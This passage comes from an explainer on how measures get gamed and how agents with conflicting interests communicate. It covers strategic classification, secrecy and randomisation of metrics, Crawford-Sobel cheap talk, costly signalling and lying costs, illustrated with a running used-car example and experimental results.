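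Reyes and colleagues also examined individual exam questions and found that private-school pupils improved across a broad range of skills, particularly those that predicted success at university. Many of these pupils seem to have prepared by learning things they later needed. This is good evidence against the assumption that higher stakes always make a measure worse, although here the better predictions came with more inequality. The finding is less reassuring for used-car buyers, who don't benefit from a seller's skill at polishing cars.

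### What happens when more people watch the same measure

Raising m has a similar effect to raising β because it also gives the seller more reason to manipulate. In *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), the earlier paper behind this model, the measure reveals more about gaming ability and less about natural actions when the stakes are higher. Showing the measure to new observers can therefore leave those who already use it less informed.

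Suppose a dealers' association starts to rank sellers by the same inspection scores, and a higher score brings a seller as much through the ranking as through the price. In the worked case, this doubles m from 1 to 2. Once everyone has re-estimated, β settles at 0.5 instead of 0.68, and the buyer's loss rises from 0.318 to 0.5. The loss rises because the sellers now have a second reason to raise the score, even though the association has left the buyer's agent and its data alone. Each new observer can gain from using the score while making it less informative for the others, and it has no reason to take that harm into account.

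### Strategic classification

Many decisions have only two outcomes, such as granting or refusing a loan. In research on strategic classification, computer scientists study how people alter their data to get the outcome they want. They usually assume that the decision-maker publishes a rule and people then respond to it, as in Frankel and Kartik's model.

For example, suppose the buyer's agent wants to accept only cars of quality 0.6 or more, and any seller will add up to 0.1 to its car's score if that gets the car accepted. A cutoff of 0.6 then accepts cars of quality 0.5. If the agent raises the cutoff to 0.7, it accepts exactly the cars it wants, although sellers of cars between 0.6 and 0.7 now have to pay for polish to get them accepted. But if some sellers can add 0.2 and others can add nothing, no cutoff accepts exactly the cars the agent wants. At 0.7, the agent refuses an unpolished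 car of quality 0.65 and accepts a polished one of quality 0.5.

*When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) lets the decision-maker decline to classify some cases. Used optimally, this option never increases the decision-maker's loss, since it could always choose to classify everyone. Abstaining can also deter manipulation when manipulation is costly enough, because a seller who pays for polish to avoid being refused may get no decision instead of a sale.

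Standard models treat the cost of manipulation as fixed, but a decision rule can change it. If buyers' agents reward shiny cars for a year, more firms will offer cheap polishing, and by the next year shine will be easier to fake. In the terms used above, today's β affects tomorrow's m. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) models decisions in two stages, where the first decision affects the range of possible costs in the second stage. In their model, a decision-maker that accounts for this effect faces less uncertainty and curbs gaming better over time.

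Performative prediction, a related field, studies what happens when each deployment of a predictive model changes the data for the next. The buyer's agent that kept re-estimating its rule until it reached 0.68 is a small example.

Much of this work assumes that people manipulate only as far as it benefits them. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) cites evidence from 2025 that people depart substantially from this assumption, and replaces it with one based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains, losses and risks. This may change the exact numbers in a model like Frankel and Kartik's, but the argument for underusing data does not require full rationality. Frankel and Kartik note that x = η + mβγ can just describe behaviour, with people manipulating more when the reward is larger and some doing so more than others.

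### Keeping the measure secret

A seller can't tailor its behaviour to a measure it doesn't know. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) lists secrecy as one of several remedies for gaming. Secrecy may also lead people who know the goal but not the measure to work towards the goal itself, since that is their best guess at what will be rewarded. Deciding some details of the measure only after everyone has acted works in much the same way.

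Secrets leak, though, because people see who gets rewarded and infer why. The staff who run a secret system may also have reasons to reveal it, especially if the results reflect on them. People who can't see how a decision was made may think it unfair, and they have little protection against officials who choose the details to favour a friend. Manheim therefore thinks secrecy works best for measures that change after each use, such as exam questions. Even there, candidates who know what kind of question usually comes up have an advantage.

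The model suggests a more serious problem with partial secrecy. Suppose every seller has a gaming ability of 0.2, so the buyer's agent can undo all the gaming by subtracting 0.2. If the agent then hides its rule and half the sellers work it out, a score of 0.7 may come from an untouched car of quality 0.7 or a polished one of quality 0.5, and the agent can't tell which. Secrecy destroys information here because it makes sellers differ in how much they game the score. It helps when it reduces everyone's gaming to a similar extent, but it can do harm when some people have better contacts or more time to study the system.

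*Bayesian Elicitation* (2019) examines a decision-maker that chooses to limit what it can observe of another agent's messages. In a large class of games with two possible actions, this does as well as fully committing in advance to how it will respond. For example, if a buyer's agent arranges to see only a coarse grade, sellers know it can't react to the exact score, even if it would want to.

### Randomising

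A decision-maker may announce that it will choose at random among several measures or sets of weights. Gaming any one measure then helps only some of the time. Manheim adds that random assignment lets the decision-maker find out later which measures worked. But people may resent a reward that depends on chance, and random weights match the decision-maker's goals less well than deliberately chosen ones.

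Whether randomising makes decisions more accurate depends on the type of decision. Suppose the buyer's agent picks β at random, with 0.4 and 0.8 equally likely. A seller that cares only about its average price responds as if β were 0.6, so it games as much as it would under a fixed 0.6. Randomising therefore leaves gaming unchanged and adds random errors to the prices. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) proves a similar result for scores that are weighted sums of several measures, showing that random scores can't do better than fixed ones.

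Randomness helps more when a decision depends on a cutoff. A seller whose car is just below a known cutoff can secure the sale with a little polish. If the cutoff is uncertain, the same polish only somewhat improves the chance of a sale, and the seller may decide not to bother. Frankel and Kartik cite Braverman and Garg, who argue that random decisions can improve accuracy in yes-or-no problems of this kind and reduce the amount people spend on manipulation.

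### Using several measures

If one test is easy to game, the buyer's agent can add another, but how much this helps depends on whether gaming one also games the other. The worked case can be extended to two tests that would each show the car's quality exactly if nobody interfered, with the buyer's agent committing to the best equal weights. The loss then falls from 0.289 to 0.088 if sellers have to game each test separately and skill at gaming one is unrelated to skill at gaming the other. It falls to 0.141 if sellers have to game each test separately but each seller is equally good at gaming both. It stays at 0.289 if a single trick raises both scores, the way thick oil might make an engine both quieter and smoother. As Manheim points out, testing pupils in more subjects does nothing about cheating if they can cheat in every subject in the same way.

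Some measures are also easier to game than others. A borrower can lower the share of their credit in use by spreading spending over more cards, without becoming any less likely to default, whereas lengthening a credit history takes years. Frankel and Kartik expect a decision-maker with several measures to reduce the weight of the more manipulable ones the most, so that harder-to-fake measures count for relatively more.

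In Ball's model, a separate scoring agency can make such weights last. The agency combines all the measures into one score, and the lender sees only that score. The best score gives some measures less weight than a statistician would, to discourage gaming, and gives others more, so that it is still right on average. A lender that saw every measure would want to correct the weights, and borrowers, expecting this, would go back to gaming. From the score alone, the lender can't tell which measure raised it, so it can't correct the weights. This wouldn't work with only one measure, because the lender could scale the score back up. A lender that could commit to its decisions directly would still lose less information than one relying on the agency and, in the cases Ball solves in detail, would put less weight on every measure.

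Adding measures makes a system harder to understand, which hampers both people who want to game it and people who want to do what it rewards. The designer has to foresee more ways of gaming, and people spend more time being measured. To choose the weights, the designer also has to know how much people vary in their ability to game each measure. Ordinary data on who defaulted can reveal this only if the rules changed while the data were being collected. But Ball cites a field experiment in which Björkegren and colleagues estimated how people manipulate their data and built a decision rule that allowed for it. Their rule outperformed one trained as if nobody would respond.

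## How much can agents with different interests tell each other when messages are free?

The sellers in the last section had to pay for polish, which limited how far they raised their scores, but a seller's agent can send messages for free. Economists call messages cheap talk when they are free, bind nobody and can't be checked. If every seller wants the highest possible price, cheap talk becomes useless to a buyer's agent, as happened with the word "excellent". Many conflicts are milder, and *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much a sender can convey when it wants only somewhat more than the receiver wants to give.

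### A dealer with a small bias

Suppose the seller is a dealer that must take back any car whose buyer feels cheated. The dealer wants buyers to overpay, but not by so much that they return the car, so its agent's ideal price is the car's quality plus a fixed amount b, the bias. The buyer's agent still wants to pay exactly what the car is worth, and before it hears anything it considers every quality from 0 to 1 equally likely. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the actual price and its ideal price.

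With a bias of 0.12, the dealer's agent would like 0.62 for a car of quality 0.5. If the buyer's agent believes any number it hears, the dealer's agent will say 0.62. If the buyer's agent learns to subtract 0.12, the dealer's agent will say 0.74 instead. A larger correction will lead to a larger claim because exaggerating further is free, so the agents can't settle on a standard exaggeration that the buyer's agent discounts.

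A cleverer language wouldn't help, because any language that revealed every quality exactly would include a message that makes the buyer's agent pay 0.62, and the agent with the car of quality 0.5 would send that message instead of the one for 0.5. The same argument rules out full honesty as an equilibrium for any bias b above 0, even 0.001.

### What the dealer's agent can credibly say

The buyer's agent can still learn something from coarser messages. Suppose two messages lead to two different prices. The dealer's agent picks the price closer to its ideal, which rises with the quality of the car, so it picks the lower price below some boundary quality and the higher price above it. The buyer's agent therefore learns from each message only that the quality lies in a certain interval. Crawford and Sobel show that equilibria take this form under much more general assumptions about what the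 two sides want. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, corrected some errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, without changing the theorem.

The bias b determines how long the intervals are. If t is the quality at the boundary between two intervals, an agent with a car of quality t must like both prices equally, since otherwise agents with slightly better or worse cars would switch messages and the boundary would move. This agent's ideal price is t + b, so the two prices must be equally far from it. The higher price is therefore 2b further above t than the lower price is below t. The buyer's agent pays the average quality in each interval, which is the interval's midpoint, so each price is half its interval's length away from t. The upper interval must therefore be 4b longer than the lower one.

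The same reasoning applies at every boundary, so each interval is 4b longer than the one before. The dealer's agent can be fairly precise about bad cars, because it doesn't want to make a car look worse than it is, but it has to be vague about good ones.

The growing lengths limit how many intervals fit between 0 and 1. If the lowest interval has length L, then N intervals have a total length of NL + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Since L has to be positive, N intervals fit only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. Two intervals fit only if b is below 1/4, three only if it is below 1/12, and four only if it is below 1/24. Once b reaches 1/4, only one interval, from 0 to 1, is possible, and the dealer's agent can convey nothing.

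When b is 0.12, two intervals fit. The lower one has length (1 − 4 × 0.12)/2 = 0.26, so the intervals run from 0 to 0.26 and from 0.26 to 1, and the buyer's agent pays 0.13 or 0.63. An agent with a car of quality 0.26 would like 0.38, which is 0.25 away from either price, so it is indifferent. An agent with a car of quality 0.2 would like 0.32. It could claim that the car is in the upper interval, but 0.63 is 0.31 above its ideal, while 0.13 is only 0.19 below, so it truthfully reports the lower interval.

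### What both sides lose

When quality is equally likely to be anywhere in an interval of length L, its average squared distance from the midpoint is L²/12. Weighting each interval by how often quality falls in it gives the buyer an expected loss of (0.26³ + 0.74³)/12, or about 0.035. With no information, the buyer's agent would always pay 0.5, and the loss would be 1/12, or about 0.083.

The dealer's expected loss is the buyer's loss plus b², which is 0.035 + 0.014, or about 0.050. The dealer suffers from every error in the price, as the buyer does. The buyer's agent also sets prices that are right on average, so they fall short of the dealer's ideal by an average of b. Both sides are worse off because the buyer's agent can't trust the dealer's. If the dealer could guarantee that its agent was honest, the price would always equal the quality, so the dealer would lose only 0.014 and the buyer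 would lose nothing.

| Bias | Most intervals possible | Buyer's loss | Dealer's loss | Dealer's loss if honesty were guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0034 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.0132 | 0.0148 | 0.0016 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.0263 | 0.0327 | 0.0064 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.0352 | 0.0496 | 0.0144 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.1458 | 0.0625 |

Even a small bias makes the dealer's messages much less informative. When b is 0.01, the top interval is about 0.26 long, so the buyer's agent can't tell a car of quality 0.75 from a perfect one. The dealer's loss is 34 times what it would be if honesty were guaranteed. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) test language models with the four smaller biases in the table and find that the models reveal far more than these equilibria allow. Other researchers have trained learning algorithms to play the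 game.

### Babbling

The losses in the table apply only if the two agents reach the most informative equilibrium. They may instead end up like the sellers' agents that called every car "excellent" and the buyer's agent that paid 0.5 whatever they said. Economists call this babbling. Neither side gains by starting to inform or listen on its own, so babbling is an equilibrium at every level of bias. Even with zero bias, when both agents want the same price, they can fail to communicate if neither expects the other to.

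There are also equilibria with fewer intervals than the maximum. With a bias of 0.04, the two agents could use one, two, three or four. Sobel and Crawford show that, under some further assumptions, both sides do best on average with the largest possible number. This gives them a reason to settle on it before the dealer's agent sees the car, but afterwards the agent may prefer fewer intervals. For example, with a bias of 0.12 and a car of quality 0.3, the agent would like a price of 0.42, so it would rather have the babbling price of 0.5 than the 0.63 it gets by telling the truth about the interval.

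### When interests conflict in less regular ways

The dealer and the buyer disagree by the same amount about every car, but other agents may agree completely in some situations and want opposite things in others. In *Communication and Common Interest*, Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013) generated thousands of random games to see how much common interest agents need to communicate with free signals. Each game has three equally likely states of the world, three signals and three acts. The sender sees the state and picks a signal, and the receiver sees the signal and picks an act. Each side's payoff for each combination of state and act is a random whole number from 0 to 99.

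Their main measure of common interest, C, is the share of pairs of acts, counted across all states, that the two sides rank the same way. It is 1 when the rankings always match and 0 when they are always reversed. Suppose a car may be good, fair or poor, and the buyer's agent may buy it, ask for repairs or walk away. The seller's agent always prefers these acts in that order. The buyer's agent has the same ranking for a good car, moves repairs to first place for a fair one, and reverses the whole ranking for a poor one. Each state has three pairs of acts to compare, which makes nine in total. The agents disagree on none of the pairs when the car is good, one when it is fair and three when it is poor. They agree on the other five, so C is 5/9, or about 0.56.

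Godfrey-Smith and Martínez sampled 1,500 games at each of the ten possible values of C. They searched each game for equilibria in which the receiver's acts depend at least partly on the state, which requires informative signals that the receiver uses. The share of games with such an equilibrium rose steadily with C. The search algorithm can miss equilibria, so the true shares may be higher.

Common interest alone doesn't guarantee communication, because the receiver also needs a reason to care about the state. If one act is best for both sides in every state, the receiver can take it without listening. When the sender ranks the acts almost the same way in every state, as a seller who always wants the sale does, informative signalling is most common across games with intermediate levels of common interest. A receiver who shared such a sender's preferences exactly would have little to learn,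 but one whose preferences differ somewhat may reach a compromise with the sender.

Informative signalling is possible even when C is 0, though it is rare. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez found only 24 such games in the random samples for this paper and its sequel, each of which included 1,500 games with C at 0. They constructed a simpler example to show how it works. The first number in each cell is the sender's payoff and the second is the receiver's.

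| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act A | 5, 5 | 2, 4 | 2, 1 |
| Act B | 6, 0 | 0, 6 | 3, 0 |
| Act C | 0, 6 | 6, 0 | 0, 3 |

In the equilibrium, the sender uses one signal in state 1 and another in state 3, and in state 2 it tosses a coin to choose between them. The receiver responds to the first signal with act A, and to the second with act B two thirds of the time and act C one third of the time. If the receiver knew the state was 1, it would choose act C, which would leave the sender with nothing. But the first signal could also come from state 2, where act C would earn the receiver nothing, so act A is better for the receiver on average.

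This equilibrium is fragile because the receiver would earn the same average payoff, 10/3, by ignoring the signals and always choosing act A. The two sides also share some interest even though C is 0, since act A gives both nearly their best outcome in state 1. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez therefore devised a stricter measure, which also takes into account whether the two sides agree that an act is better or worse than the average for that state. They found a few informative equilibria even when this measure was zero. They don't claim this for games in which one side's gain is always the other's loss.

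An equilibrium may also be hard to reach. In the sequel, *Common Interest and Signaling Games*, Martínez and Godfrey-Smith (2015) simulated populations of senders and receivers in which successful strategies spread. For each value of C, they ran 1,500 games from 1,000 random starting points each. The share of runs that ended with communication rose with C almost exactly as the share of games with informative equilibria had in the first study (correlation 0.999).

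When C was 0, about one run in fifty still ended with communication, according to the reported figures. Most of these runs cycled, as receivers learned to exploit the signals and senders then changed what the signals meant. None was settling into an informative equilibrium. This communication disappeared when mutation was added to the simulation, so it probably matters little outside the model. The steady relationship between common interest and communication is more robust, since it held with mutation too. But because the payoffs were random, the simulation can't show how often each kind of conflict occurs in nature or in trade.

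### People reveal more than the theory predicts

Cai and Wang (2003; journal version 2006) tested the theory on UCLA students in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*. In each round, the sender saw a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent the receiver a message about it. The receiver then chose a whole number from 1 to 9. Receivers earned the most by matching the secret number, and senders earned the most if the receiver's choice exceeded it by a known bias of 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4. Everyone saw the payoffs, and no two people played each other more than once.

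With a bias of 0.5, full honesty is an equilibrium. The secret numbers are two apart, so a sender that claims the next number up moves the choice by 2, which overshoots its ideal by 1.5. With a bias of 1.2, the best equilibrium only separates 1 and 3 from the higher numbers, and with a bias of 2 it only separates 1 from the rest. With a bias of 4, babbling is the only equilibrium, and the receiver should always choose 5. The table compares these predictions with what people did. A correlation of 1 means two quantities move together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

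| Bias | Secret number and message: predicted | Observed | Secret number and choice: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

As predicted, messages became less informative as the bias grew. But at the three larger biases, they were more informative than any equilibrium allows, a pattern researchers call overcommunication. Receivers also relied on the messages too much. With a bias of 4, they earned an average of 65.84 points per round, while ignoring every message and choosing 5 would have given them an expected 71.59.

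The messages did contain information that a careful receiver could have used. When the bias was 4 and the message was 5, the secret number averaged only 3.25, because many senders who saw a 1 added the bias and sent 5. Against such senders, a receiver does better to discount messages than to trust or ignore them. Cai and Wang calculate that in a 31-round session with this bias, a receiver who believed every message would have averaged 58.16 points, while one who responded optimally to senders' actual behavior would have averaged 76.56.

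### Why people overcommunicate

One possible explanation is that receivers defer to senders as experts. Cai and Wang tested this in a session where the sender's own information was unreliable one time in ten. People communicated about as much as before, which counts against the idea.

Cai and Wang prefer explanations based on limits in how people reason. In one, level-k thinking, the simplest senders tell the truth and the simplest receivers believe them. Senders one level up expect to be believed, so they name the number they want chosen, and receivers at that level subtract the bias. Senders at the next level always say 9, and receivers at that level ignore them. Of the 32 people in the long session, only two consistently told the truth as senders. Eight named the number they wanted, ten always said 9, four sent the messages that worked best given how receivers actually behaved, and eight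 fitted no type. Much of the surplus information therefore probably came from people who exaggerated predictably. These types reproduce the observed correlations well or badly depending on how one treats the people who fitted none of them, and Cai and Wang don't consider the result conclusive.

Their other explanation is that people judge their opponents correctly but make mistakes, and that mistakes that lose more points are rarer. Fitted to the same session, this model predicts a correlation of 0.33 between secret numbers and messages, compared with 0.38 in the data. But it predicts that senders earn about 24 points per round, and they earned about 37.

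People might also tell the truth because they dislike lying or care about the person they are talking to. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, compared these motives with strategic thinking in an experiment with 240 students in Hong Kong. In the main task, a sender saw a colour, blue or green, and told a receiver, truthfully or not, which it was. The receiver then picked one of three actions. If the colour was blue, both wanted action X, which paid each of them 80. If it was green, the receiver wanted action Y, which paid the sender only 10. The sender would then gain if the receiver believed the colour was blue and chose X, which paid the sender 30. Action Z always paid each of them 50. In equilibrium, the receiver learns nothing from the message and chooses Z.

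Two thirds of the students played in teams of two. Before deciding, each member wrote a note for their partner to read, saying what they expected the other side to do and why they favoured a particular choice. Most truthful messages were the sender's best choice given those expectations. For example, a sender who sees green and expects the receiver to answer "green" with Z and "blue" with X earns more by telling the truth. Senders also knew which rounds would count towards the receiver's pay. This should have made a difference if they were being generous, but none was detectable.

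The students also rolled two dice and reported the lower number for money, with nobody to deceive. Their honesty in this task was a poor predictor of their honesty towards a receiver. Lafky and colleagues conclude that mistaken expectations about other people explain most overcommunication. But people who want to be honest may persuade themselves that honesty will earn them more, and their stated expectations can't fully rule this out.

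If overcommunication depends on mistaken expectations, experience might reduce it. Cai and Wang found no clear trend over 31 rounds, but their players met a new opponent each round and saw only the results of their own games. They cite an earlier experiment by Andreas Blume and three co-authors in which people played 60 rounds, met the same opponents repeatedly and saw summaries of other pairs' results. Over time, those senders revealed their information less often and the receivers became less gullible. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, Minozzi and Woon (2016) had two senders with private motives address the same receiver at once. These senders also revealed too much at first, but they exaggerated increasingly during the experiment, and communication began to break down.

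## When do costs keep a message honest?

A dealer's agent with a bias of 0.12 can't reveal a car's exact quality with a free message, because a bigger claim costs no more than a smaller one. A costly message can reveal more if the cost deters some senders but not others.

### Signals that only some senders can afford

Suppose a seller's agent can enter the car in an endurance run before the sale. Any seller gains 10 if buyers believe the car is good. The run costs 6 in fuel and wear for a good car and 14 for a poor one, because more of its parts break. If buyers' agents accept the run as proof of quality, the owner of a good car comes out 4 ahead by entering, while the owner of a poor car would lose 4. Only good cars enter, so the buyers' agents are right to accept the proof.

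A run that cost every owner the same would not show which cars are good. If it cost 6, every owner would enter, and if it cost 14, none would. The run separates good cars from bad only if the benefit of being believed is more than the cost of entering a good car and less than the cost of entering a bad one.

Spence's 1973 explanation of education has this structure. If able workers find studying easier, a degree can be worth the effort for them but not for others, and an employer can infer ability from the degree even if the course taught nothing useful. Jeitschko and Normann list later applications, including product quality, monetary policy and litigation, and note that biologists used the same insight.

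Zahavi's 1975 version is known as the handicap principle. A peacock's tail takes energy to grow and makes life harder, so a large one is evidence that its owner is strong enough to bear the burden. Peahens that prefer large tails therefore get better fathers for their young. Alan Grafen modelled the idea mathematically in 1990. *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom, 2001) restates his model with a male's quality q between 0.2 and 0.8. A display of size s multiplies the male's fitness by q to the power s, so a display of size 1 leaves the best male with 80 per cent of his fitness and the worst with 20 per cent. A male's fitness is also proportional to r to the power 0.3, where r is the response he gets from females.

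In the equilibrium where the worst males don't display and females infer every male's quality correctly, the best male's display is about 0.59 in size and reduces his fitness by 12 per cent. If the worst male copied it, the better response from females would raise his fitness by 52 per cent, but the display would reduce it by 61 per cent. He doesn't copy it because he would be about 42 per cent worse off overall.

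Zack M. Davis, who posed the firefly puzzle, argues more generally that communication requires either common interests or signals that cost some senders more than others. If a gazelle and a cheetah had a telegraph wire between them, every gazelle would report that it was too fast to catch, and the cheetah would have no reason to learn the code. But a healthy gazelle can leap stiff-legged into the air, higher than a weak or injured one could, so a cheetah can learn something about its condition from the leap.

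The claim is a good guide, but the difference can be in the benefit instead of the cost. In a model by the biologist Charles Godfray, begging for food costs every chick in a nest the same, since the noise may attract a predator whether or not the chick is hungry. Suppose begging costs 6, and a meal is worth 10 to a hungry chick and 3 to a fed one, so only the hungry chick begs. Common interest is also a matter of degree, as the random games in the last section showed.

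### What deters a liar

The endurance run keeps poor cars out because it would cost their owners 14. Owners of good cars spend 6 on it, which deters nobody, and they would be better off without that cost. The seller's agent could instead state that the car is good and agree to pay 14 if it turns out to be poor. As long as the truth comes out, an honest seller then pays nothing and a liar still loses 4 overall.

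Lachmann and colleagues correct the handicap principle on this point. Honesty depends on what it would cost to deviate from the equilibrium, so the signals that senders actually use can be free. In their simplest example, an animal can signal any quality up to its own at no cost but dies if it signals a higher one. Every animal then signals its true quality.

Costs can also rise smoothly. With many grades of quality, each sender has to be deterred from claiming slightly more than the truth. At the true level, the cost of a claim therefore has to rise as fast as the benefit of being believed. The cost can stay close to zero up to that point and then rise sharply. Lachmann and colleagues constructed smooth cost functions of this kind for both Grafen's and Godfray's models. In Grafen's model, honest males then lose at most about 1 per cent of their fitness, compared with up to 16 per cent under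 his own formula. Grafen and Godfray had found that honesty required waste because each had assumed a particular form for the costs.

This doesn't mean that signals in nature usually have no cost. The cost of a peacock's tail falls on his own body, which limits how that cost can vary with the tail's size. A peahen also can't check whether the tail accurately indicates his genetic quality, because that quality shows up only later, in the survival and fertility of her young. Male house sparrows have a black bib whose size indicates how well they fight. Growing a larger bib has little cost, but other sparrows attack birds whose bibs exaggerate their strength. They can check whether a bib is accurate by coming closer or, at worst, by starting a fight.

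Lachmann and colleagues therefore predict low-cost signals where interests coincide or where the receiver can verify the claim, and costly ones elsewhere. They also expect costs that receivers impose to last longer than the costs of producing a signal. Natural selection favours senders that produce the signal at lower cost, which may eventually make it worthless, but senders can't reduce a cost that other animals impose on them.

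Receivers who punish lies sometimes punish honest senders by mistake. If buyers' agents misread one honest claim in twenty as a lie and charge the seller 14, an honest seller loses an average of 0.7 per sale. The more sharply the penalty rises for claims just above the truth, the more it matters that both sides read the claim precisely.

The correction also changes what counts as a test of the theory. Many field studies measured the cost of animals' signals and often, but not always, found one. According to Lachmann and colleagues, those measurements provide little evidence, since honest signalling is compatible with any cost, including zero. An experimenter would have to alter the signals, for instance by enlarging a sparrow's bib, and see what happens to the bird.

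### Why words can be cheap

Saying "excellent" takes about as much effort as saying "poor", so the effort of speaking can't keep people honest. Some researchers therefore concluded that the handicap principle didn't apply to language. Lachmann and colleagues argue that language works like the sparrow's bib. If listeners punish liars, words can have arbitrary meanings and cost honest speakers almost nothing.

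One example is a used-car dealer whose car does 20 miles to the gallon. If the dealer says 30, the buyer will be angry when they find out and may sue, start a fight or ruin the dealer's reputation. Saying 10 would be just as false, but the buyer is unlikely to mind. People punish misleading claims that help the speaker or harm the listener, so the cost to the speaker rises steeply for lies in one direction and stays flat for lies in the other. When costs take this form, honest signals cost the speaker little.

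Punishment by listeners also allows people to combine words into sentences. For example, someone might ask a relative for food in a language of six words, "goat", "rabbit", "apple", "one", "two" and "three", which allow nine different requests. If each word had its own production cost, as a tail does, "two" would have to cost enough to stop a person who needs one goat from asking for two. It would then be too costly to use for apples. No set of costs for the six words would make all nine requests both honest and worth making. A listener can instead judge the whole sentence and punish someone who asked for two goats but needed one.

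Lachmann and colleagues call this a sketch. They had no formal model of how punishment would keep arbitrary meanings stable, and they left open why anyone would bother to punish a liar. They expect people to resort to costly displays, such as conspicuous spending, when they meet only once, when nobody can verify the claim, or when a liar gains more from the lie than the punishment takes away.

### Language inflation

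Lying usually has some cost, but not an extreme one. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, mentions fines for people caught by tax auditors, the time a manager spends falsifying accounts, and a dislike of lying. When these costs increase with the size of the lie, senders exaggerate by a predictable amount.

Let θ (theta) be the quality of the dealer's car and m the quality the dealer's agent claims. As before, the dealer loses the square of the gap between the price and its ideal price, θ + b. It now also has a lying cost of k(m − θ)², where k measures how costly lies are. Suppose the dealer's agent always adds d to the true quality and the buyer's agent always subtracts d. The price then equals the quality, which is b below the dealer's ideal price.

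If the agent raises its claim by a further tiny amount ε, the price rises by ε and the dealer's loss from the price falls by about 2bε. The agent's lying cost rises by about 2kdε. These changes balance when b = kd, so d = b/k. The agent would exaggerate more if d were smaller than this and less if it were larger.

With a bias of 0.12 and k at 0.5, the exaggeration is 0.24. The seller's agent claims 0.74 for a car of quality 0.5, and the buyer's agent subtracts 0.24 and pays 0.5. Without the lying cost, the seller's agent would have claimed more.

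The dealer pays b²/k, or 0.0288, for lies that deceive no informed buyer. It can't save the money by telling the truth, because the buyer's agent would subtract 0.24 from an honest claim of 0.5 and pay 0.26. The dealer would gain if lying became more expensive, because a higher k reduces both the exaggeration and the amount the dealer spends on it. Halving k to 0.25 doubles both.

A single naive buyer would overpay by the full b/k, or 0.24.

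Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, prove that lying costs can support full revelation of this kind if quality has no upper limit. The exaggeration is exactly b/k at every quality only if quality also has no lower limit. If the worst possible quality is 0, the agent for the worst car tells the truth, and the exaggeration grows towards b/k as quality rises. In the example above, the exaggeration reaches half of b/k at a quality of about 0.05 and nine tenths of b/k at about 0.34.

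Naive receivers can lead a sender to inflate messages even when lying costs nothing. Suppose an analyst recommends a share to a crowd of investors, a quarter of whom believe whatever the analyst says. The analyst cares only about the average response and wants it to be 0.12 above the truth. The informed investors work out the truth, so the naive quarter's response has to be 0.48 too high to raise the average by 0.12. In general, Kartik and colleagues find that the sender adds b divided by the naive share, where b is how far above the truth the sender wants the average response to be. The average always ends up where the analyst wants it, so a smaller naive share means a larger loss for each naive investor.

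A sender that faces one receiver, who is naive with probability 1/4, also adds 0.48, but it never gets the response it wants. An informed receiver's response is 0.12 too low, and a naive receiver's is 0.36 too high. The risk of overshooting with a naive receiver limits the exaggeration.

Kartik and colleagues use these results to explain why regulators might force banks to separate their analysts from the staff who sell shares. If messages are free and all investors are informed, a bank would want this separation anyway, because its bias destroys information without moving the average response. If some investors are naive, the bank can profit from its bias at their expense. Mandatory separation would protect naive investors without harming informed ones, who can decode the reports either way.

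### When a claim can go no higher

In the running example, the highest possible quality is 1, so the agent for a car of quality 0.9 can't claim 1.14. Kartik shows that this limit makes full revelation impossible, whatever the cost of lying, in equilibria where agents for better cars never make lower claims. In the equilibria he focuses on, agents for the worse cars reveal the cars' quality through inflated claims, and agents for the best cars all claim that their cars are perfect.

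With b at 0.12 and k at 0.5, a car of quality 0.1 is advertised at 0.26 and one of quality 0.5 at 0.73, and the buyer's agent can work out the true quality of each. All cars of quality above about 0.71 are advertised at 1, and the buyer's agent pays 0.86 for them. The table applies Kartik's formulas to other lying costs. Its first row shows the most informative equilibrium with costless messages.

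| Lying cost k | Cars whose quality is fully revealed | Buyer's loss | Dealer's loss | Part of dealer's loss spent on lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.0352 | 0.0496 | 0 |
| 0.25 | below 0.56 | 0.0070 | 0.0443 | 0.0228 |
| 0.5 | below 0.71 | 0.0020 | 0.0354 | 0.0190 |
| 1 | below 0.83 | 0.0004 | 0.0269 | 0.0121 |

Here both sides do better when lying is costly. The dealer pays for its lies, but it gains more from the accurate prices.

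Lying costs also help when free messages would convey nothing. Kartik shows that a dealer with a bias of 0.3 can still reveal the quality of some of its worst cars if k is above 0.05.

Lying costs can also change who should make the decision. If the buyer let the dealer set the price, it would always be 0.12 too high, for a loss of 0.0144. This is better than listening to free messages but worse than listening to a dealer with a lying cost of 0.25.

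When lying costs are very small, nearly every car is advertised as perfect. The agents can still communicate through their choice of words, since "perfect" and "absolutely perfect" make the same claim at the same cost. Choosing one phrase over the other costs nothing, so the choice can convey only the broad intervals described in the last section.

De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) found some experimental support for this model. They let senders use free messages, visibly throw money away, or do both. Senders preferred free messages. As their interests moved further from the receiver's, communication through free messages tended to break down, and senders with high values began to burn money to make their words more credible. Of the explanations compared, Kartik's lying costs fitted the choices best. But this doesn't show that conscience caused the surplus honesty, since the mistaken expectations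 that Lafky and colleagues found could also produce it.

### Reports tied to a private reference

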